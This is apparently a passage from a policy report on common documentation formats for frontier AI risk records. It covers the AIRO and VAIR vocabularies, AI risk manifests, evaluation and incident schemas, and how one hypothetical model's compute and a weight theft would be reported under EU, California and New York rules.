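Golpayegani and colleagues tried AIRO and VAIR on three systems: Proctify, Uber's facial check on its drivers, and a Spanish police system that estimates the risk of repeated domestic violence. They used published accounts of incidents for the last two. They also ran automatic checks for logical errors and common design mistakes. These tests show that the vocabularies can express what is already known about a system, but the paper does not apply them in a real organisation.

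The researchers also analysed 121 works that cite their earlier papers, ten of which appear in both the AIRO and VAIR counts. Of the 63 works that cite AIRO, 22 reuse it in some form, as do 8 of the 58 that cite VAIR. IBM Research used AIRO in a tool for cataloguing AI risks, and researchers at Nokia Bell Labs adopted the five-concept test. Only two studies used AIRO through DPV, the version backed by an organisation.

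The citations show decent uptake for an academic vocabulary, but they don't show that two organisations can exchange a record and read it the same way. Ryan's trial at Upsilon suggests that organisations would need more than a shared vocabulary to do this.

The main problem for frontier models is coverage. AIRO has a term for a general-purpose model, but Golpayegani and colleagues concentrated on AI systems because the Act manages the risks of models differently. A frontier vocabulary would need agreed terms for a test run, a jailbreak, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities, internal use, and the different kinds of safeguard. The W3C group could encode and publish these terms, since it has already extended its vocabulary to a second law without breaking support for the first. Its members are less well placed to decide what counts as a serious attempt to make a model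 plan a cyberattack, so the government AI institutes that run such tests could write those definitions.

### AI risk manifests

The schema layer determines which fields a record must have. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general schema, the AI risk manifest, or AI nutrition label. The manifest is a signed JSON or YAML file that accompanies an AI system, as a bill of materials accompanies software. Regulators in different countries would read the same facts and apply their own thresholds.

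Their longest example describes a tool that ranks job applicants. The manifest identifies the version by its hash, rules out hiring decisions without human review, and discloses that the training data contains too few candidates with unusual educational backgrounds. It also gives test results, energy use, monitoring plans, and the hashes of two audit reports. A buyer could learn a good deal from it in a few minutes.

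The proposal requires comparable measures of bias, energy use and data origin. A regulator could not learn from any of these whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The manifest can include security tests and extra modules, but the modules would have to hold nearly everything the Code of Practice covers on systemic risk.

The example is also ambiguous in ways that would cause problems for any program reading it. It reports one fairness measure as 0.04 with a threshold of 0.05 and another as 0.82 with a threshold of 0.80. The first should be below its threshold and the second above, but no field records the direction. The OSCAL extension by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues has an `operator` field for this. A "prompt injection pass rate" of 0.93 presumably means that the tool resisted 93% of attempts to hijack it with hidden instructions, but it could also mean that 93% succeeded.

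Even the field names vary. The blocks named `bias_metrics` and `energy_use` in the paper's short example are named `fairness` and `energy` in the long one. Wasi and colleagues' conference slides use `risk_class` where the paper uses `risk_classification`. These are slips in an illustration, and a standards committee would fix them quickly, but software written for one version could not read another.

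The paper mentions US state initiatives but otherwise treats the American approach as voluntary, though California's SB 53 had already taken effect when the paper appeared. Its examples have fields only for the EU's risk tiers and NIST's framework.

Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that signing a value doesn't make it true, and they want independent auditors to rerun tests on the same data. They also reply to the objection that standards favour large companies by arguing that small ones already suffer most from complying with several incompatible regimes. That seems right for a company that makes a hiring tool, but it matters less for frontier developers, which can afford the paperwork.

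The paper's adoption plan starts with public buyers, who would demand manifests within a year or two. Large cloud providers would agree on a schema after about three years, and ISO might ratify it after four or five. FedRAMP's experience suggests that a government's buying power may not be enough to drive adoption if agencies can't use the files. The paper reports no trial of the manifest with a real system, buyer or regulator.

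### Schemas for frontier records

*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) made a narrower proposal that fits frontier models better. The AI Office would publish a template for summarising an evaluation, with fields for the model version, the evaluators' credentials and access, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, the statistics, the hazards covered and the known limitations. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the evaluation met local requirements without repeating it. Christoph wanted the template published before enforcement began in August 2026. The AI Office does not appear to have published one, although the Commission has a template for reporting incidents.

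Separate schemas that share identifiers would be easier to maintain than one large schema for everything, because training data and incidents have little in common.

| Record | Closest existing schema | Main gap for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Croissant | How the developer filtered private data |
| Training run | Model Documentation Form | Computing operations for each stage of training |
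| Test result | Every Eval Ever | Compulsory settings and number of runs |
| Safeguard | OSCAL, for security controls | Versions covered, dates in use, share of planted cases caught |
| Release decision | FedRAMP's Security Decision Record | Results that would change the decision; internal disagreement |
| Incident | The Commission's incident template | Separate times for the event, its discovery and its confirmation |

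The organisations behind Croissant and Every Eval Ever could maintain the first and third. In Europe, the AI Office is the obvious choice to maintain the others, because it will receive the records. It could test drafts with the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which has elected one co-chair from civil society and one from business (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Mapping records to legal duties

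A record of a test becomes evidence of compliance when someone connects it to a duty. The standard should keep these connections in a separate file, so that when lawmakers amend an article, officials can update that file without developers having to change their old records.

*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shows how much of this work software can do. A script divides the amended AI Act into articles, paragraphs and points. A language model then extracts duties, permissions and exemptions from 30 articles and annexes, and a second model from another company accepts or rejects each one. When a user supplies a system's documentation, the tool looks for 44 facts, quotes the line where it finds each one, and uses fixed rules to derive the system's risk level. It then writes requirements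 for that system, each with a reference to the Act.

The researchers tried the tool on a program that ranks CVs and one that analyses medical scans. Five experts in AI ethics rated a sample of 37 requirements, and the majority found nearly all of them correct. The documentation was the weak point, leaving 38 of the 44 facts unknown for the first program and 39 for the second. Some of those gaps are harmless, because a developer has little reason to state that a CV program isn't a prohibited system, but a mapping can't produce evidence from facts that nobody recorded.

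The experts also disagreed about how the law classifies the scan program. Three considered it high-risk, one thought it was prohibited, and one couldn't tell. A mapping file has to choose one reading, so the authority that enforces the law should publish the file. If vendors write their own, the files will differ, as today's compliance checkers do. The tool covers high-risk systems, but Articles 53 and 55 on general-purpose models still need an equivalent.

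### EN 18286, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's documentation work

In the EU, harmonised standards officially link a company's practice to the law. The first one for the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, long known by its draft name, prEN 18286. According to Digital Policy Alert, the European standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect on 14 October, when the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires from providers of high-risk systems, including how they control and document a system throughout its life.

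ISO/IEC 42001 is more general, and companies anywhere have been able to use it since 2023. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* lists the European version at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on a draft, with publication forecast for January 2028. Both are management standards, which an auditor can use to check whether a company has a procedure for keeping test records. But two companies can follow the same procedure and keep records that no program can compare.

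StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes another European document, which will explain how the harmonised standards and their key terms relate to each other. That document could help whoever writes a vocabulary, although it will contain no requirements and is aimed at providers of high-risk systems.

Standards for frontier models will take longer. Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, also provides for standards on general-purpose models, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes current work only on high-risk systems. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission had postponed the general-purpose standards to test the Code of Practice first. The delay could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

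In the United States, NIST has been working on a standard for documenting AI systems and data, beginning with a "zero draft", an early text for a standards body to start from. Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026) describes a discussion of the draft with companies early that year, when it was not yet a final framework. NIST's idea is a common template with defined fields, plus "profiles" in which each sector specifies how the fields apply to it. A profile for frontier AI would suit this design well, though the sectors mentioned are finance, healthcare and the creative industries.

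The people who write a standard influence what companies have to reveal. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), from 27 November, concerns the bodies that develop the harmonised standards. Developers' staff would be the natural experts for a frontier standard, so outsiders would have good reason to want to see who proposed or removed each field.

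### One model under EU, California and New York rules

Suppose a developer trains a model in early 2027 and records the computing operations for each stage.

| Stage | Operations |
|---|---|
| Original training run | 8.5 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Generating synthetic training data | 0.8 × 10^25 |

All three jurisdictions could use these figures but might add them up differently. A recital of the AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data, which makes the European total 1.03 × 10^26. SB 53 counts the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. It doesn't mention synthetic data, so the developer could reasonably report 9.5 × 10^25 in California. New York's amended law largely follows California's.

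The model is about ten times over the European threshold of 10^25 operations and just under California's threshold of 10^26. If the shared format had a single `training_compute` field and the developer entered the European total, which is above 10^26, software in California would wrongly treat the model as covered. If the developer then added 0.7 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the Californian total would rise to 1.02 × 10^26 and SB 53 would apply. The format therefore needs a figure for each stage and version, and each regulator needs its own formula for calculating the total.

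Suppose that on 1 March 2027 the developer, which has signed the Code of Practice and is large enough to be covered by New York's law, discovers that someone has stolen the new version's weights. Nobody is hurt. On 10 March it learns that the thieves have used the model in an attack that injured several people.

| | EU, under the Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft without injuries | Reportable | Not reportable | Probably not reportable |
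| Theft that leads to injuries | Reportable | Reportable | Probably reportable |
| Time limit | 5 days for stolen weights | 15 days | 72 hours |
| First report due | 6 March | 25 March | 13 March |
| Recipient | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The Code counts the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach regardless of the consequences, while SB 53 counts it as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. SB 53 shortens its reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European deadlines vary with the type of harm, and Christoph notes that the criteria for a serious incident remain partly unspecified.

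The developer could write most of the record once, because the model's identifier, the time of the theft, the time of its discovery, the number of people injured and the steps taken are the same in every jurisdiction. The deadline, the recipient and the reasons the event qualifies as an incident depend on the law. A shared field called `reportable` would have been wrong in at least one jurisdiction between 1 and 10 March, whichever value the developer chose. Even the time of discovery needs care, because one law may count the deadline from the first alert and another from when staff confirm what happened.

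A common format would save the developer from describing the theft three times, but only lawmakers can set a single threshold, definition and deadline.

### Transport and queries

Europe has the beginnings of a transport layer in EU SEND and the Commission's power to demand API access. California and New York could accept the same files, but each would need a system to receive them. Setting one up should be easier for New York's Department of Financial Services, which already collects data from banks.

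A regulator also has to find the right record among thousands. AICat, which Golpayegani and colleagues helped develop, extends a W3C vocabulary for data catalogues so that registers can list AI systems and their components in the same way. They designed it with the EU's database of high-risk systems in mind. A similar catalogue for frontier developers could list every test and its date without revealing the results.

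The regulator could keep copies of the records or query the developer's own database. Copies would be a valuable target for thieves. Queries would show the developer what interests the regulator, and the developer could change an answer before sending it. A reasonable compromise would be for the regulator to hold the catalogue and a hash of every record, while the developer holds the most sensitive contents. The regulator should maintain this system, since it has to answer for any leak.

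### Access rules that protect secrets

In the theft example, if the developer sent one file to all three authorities on 6 March, California's authority would learn about an incident that state law did not yet require anyone to report. Some developers would volunteer that information, but others would avoid the common format so as not to disclose it early. Each field therefore needs a list of permitted readers.

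The Code's Model Documentation Form already marks the intended readers of each item, but it has no standard way to show that information has been withheld. A useful marker would give the reason, name the body that holds the full text, and include a hash of that text so that an auditor could later confirm what was withheld. ODRL, W3C's language for permissions and prohibitions, might express the access rules. Golpayegani and colleagues have extended it to describe the permitted uses of an AI system, but not who may read a record about one.

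Fields that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when a reader combines them. The manifest for the hiring tool lists 42,000 kilowatt-hours for training and the A100 chip. If the developer trained on those chips, and each draws about 400 watts, a rival can work out that training took roughly 105,000 chip-hours and at most about 1.2 × 10^23 operations. Whoever sets the access rules would have to consider groups of fields, and only the authorities can settle who has a legal right to each group.

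### Versions and conformance tests

European investigators may have to read a 2026 record in 2036, so a standard has to keep old terms when it adds new ones. VAIR is a good precedent because Golpayegani and colleagues kept its terms for uses that lawmakers removed from the high-risk list while the AI Act was still a draft. A file that contains one of those terms still makes sense, even though the term no longer has the same legal effect. Each record should also give the editions of the schema, vocabulary and legal mapping that its author used.

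Wasi and colleagues warn that frequent updates to the standard would tire companies out and force them to renew certificates constantly. They suggest a new main edition every few years, with smaller modules that can change more often. For frontier models, the list of hazards and tests probably belongs in the modules and the identifiers in the main edition.

Conformance tests show whether software follows the standard. The maintainer would publish sample files, and every program would have to accept the correct ones and reject those with known faults. The faulty files should include errors of meaning, such as a threshold without a direction or a score without a model version, because ordinary format checks miss these. Another test would send a record from one vendor's program to another's and back, and compare the result with the original. Nobody seems to have published such tests for frontier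 safety records. The AI Office could give software makers the tests before the first filing, as the US bank regulators did with their formulas.

### One universal format or several convertible ones

Six developers that each use their own format and report to three regulators with different forms need 18 converters. If everyone converts to and from a common format, nine are enough. The saving grows as more countries regulate, which is the best argument for a universal format.

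Missing data and undefined terms are a bigger problem than the number of converters, because no converter can supply a missing number of test runs or an agreed meaning for "moderate risk". Once developers share identifiers, definitions and a short list of compulsory fields, the choice of file format matters little. Without these, a universal format would mostly produce files that look comparable but are not.

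Political reasons also favour conversion. Christoph expects countries that mainly import AI to accept European documentation if it is cheap to reuse, while countries that want their own AI industry may prefer their own rules even at a higher cost. Both groups could still agree on what an evaluation report must contain, because that wouldn't oblige them to accept the report's conclusion. Christoph suggests that the international network of AI safety institutes, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, could agree on these minimum contents.

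### Standardising now or waiting for better tests

The Commission has a reasonable case for delay. Tests of dangerous capabilities change quickly, so a standard that named today's benchmarks might be obsolete before anyone approved it, and developers could then spend their time passing outdated tests. Wasi and colleagues favour early standards but concede that a manifest could become "compliance theater" without better evaluation methods.

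Waiting to set a standard also has drawbacks, because developers will get used to their own layouts and may not record fields that regulators later need. A regulator who wants to compare models from 2026 and 2029 can't add the number of runs to the 2026 records if the developer didn't keep it.

The two sides are partly talking about different layers. The AI Act went through seven versions while Golpayegani and colleagues worked on AIRO and VAIR. By their own assessment, the core concepts hardly changed, but the lists of specific terms needed repeated revision. Frontier testing may be less stable than a law in draft, but a regulator will still want to know which version of a model someone tested, how often, with what tools and with how much access, whichever benchmark is popular.

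A first edition could therefore make those fields compulsory now, along with the computing operations for each stage of training and the times of each incident. It should leave out pass marks and any overall safety score until there is better evidence that the tests predict harm. The Code of Practice already has a two-year review cycle, and each review would be a natural time to decide which custom fields to make standard.
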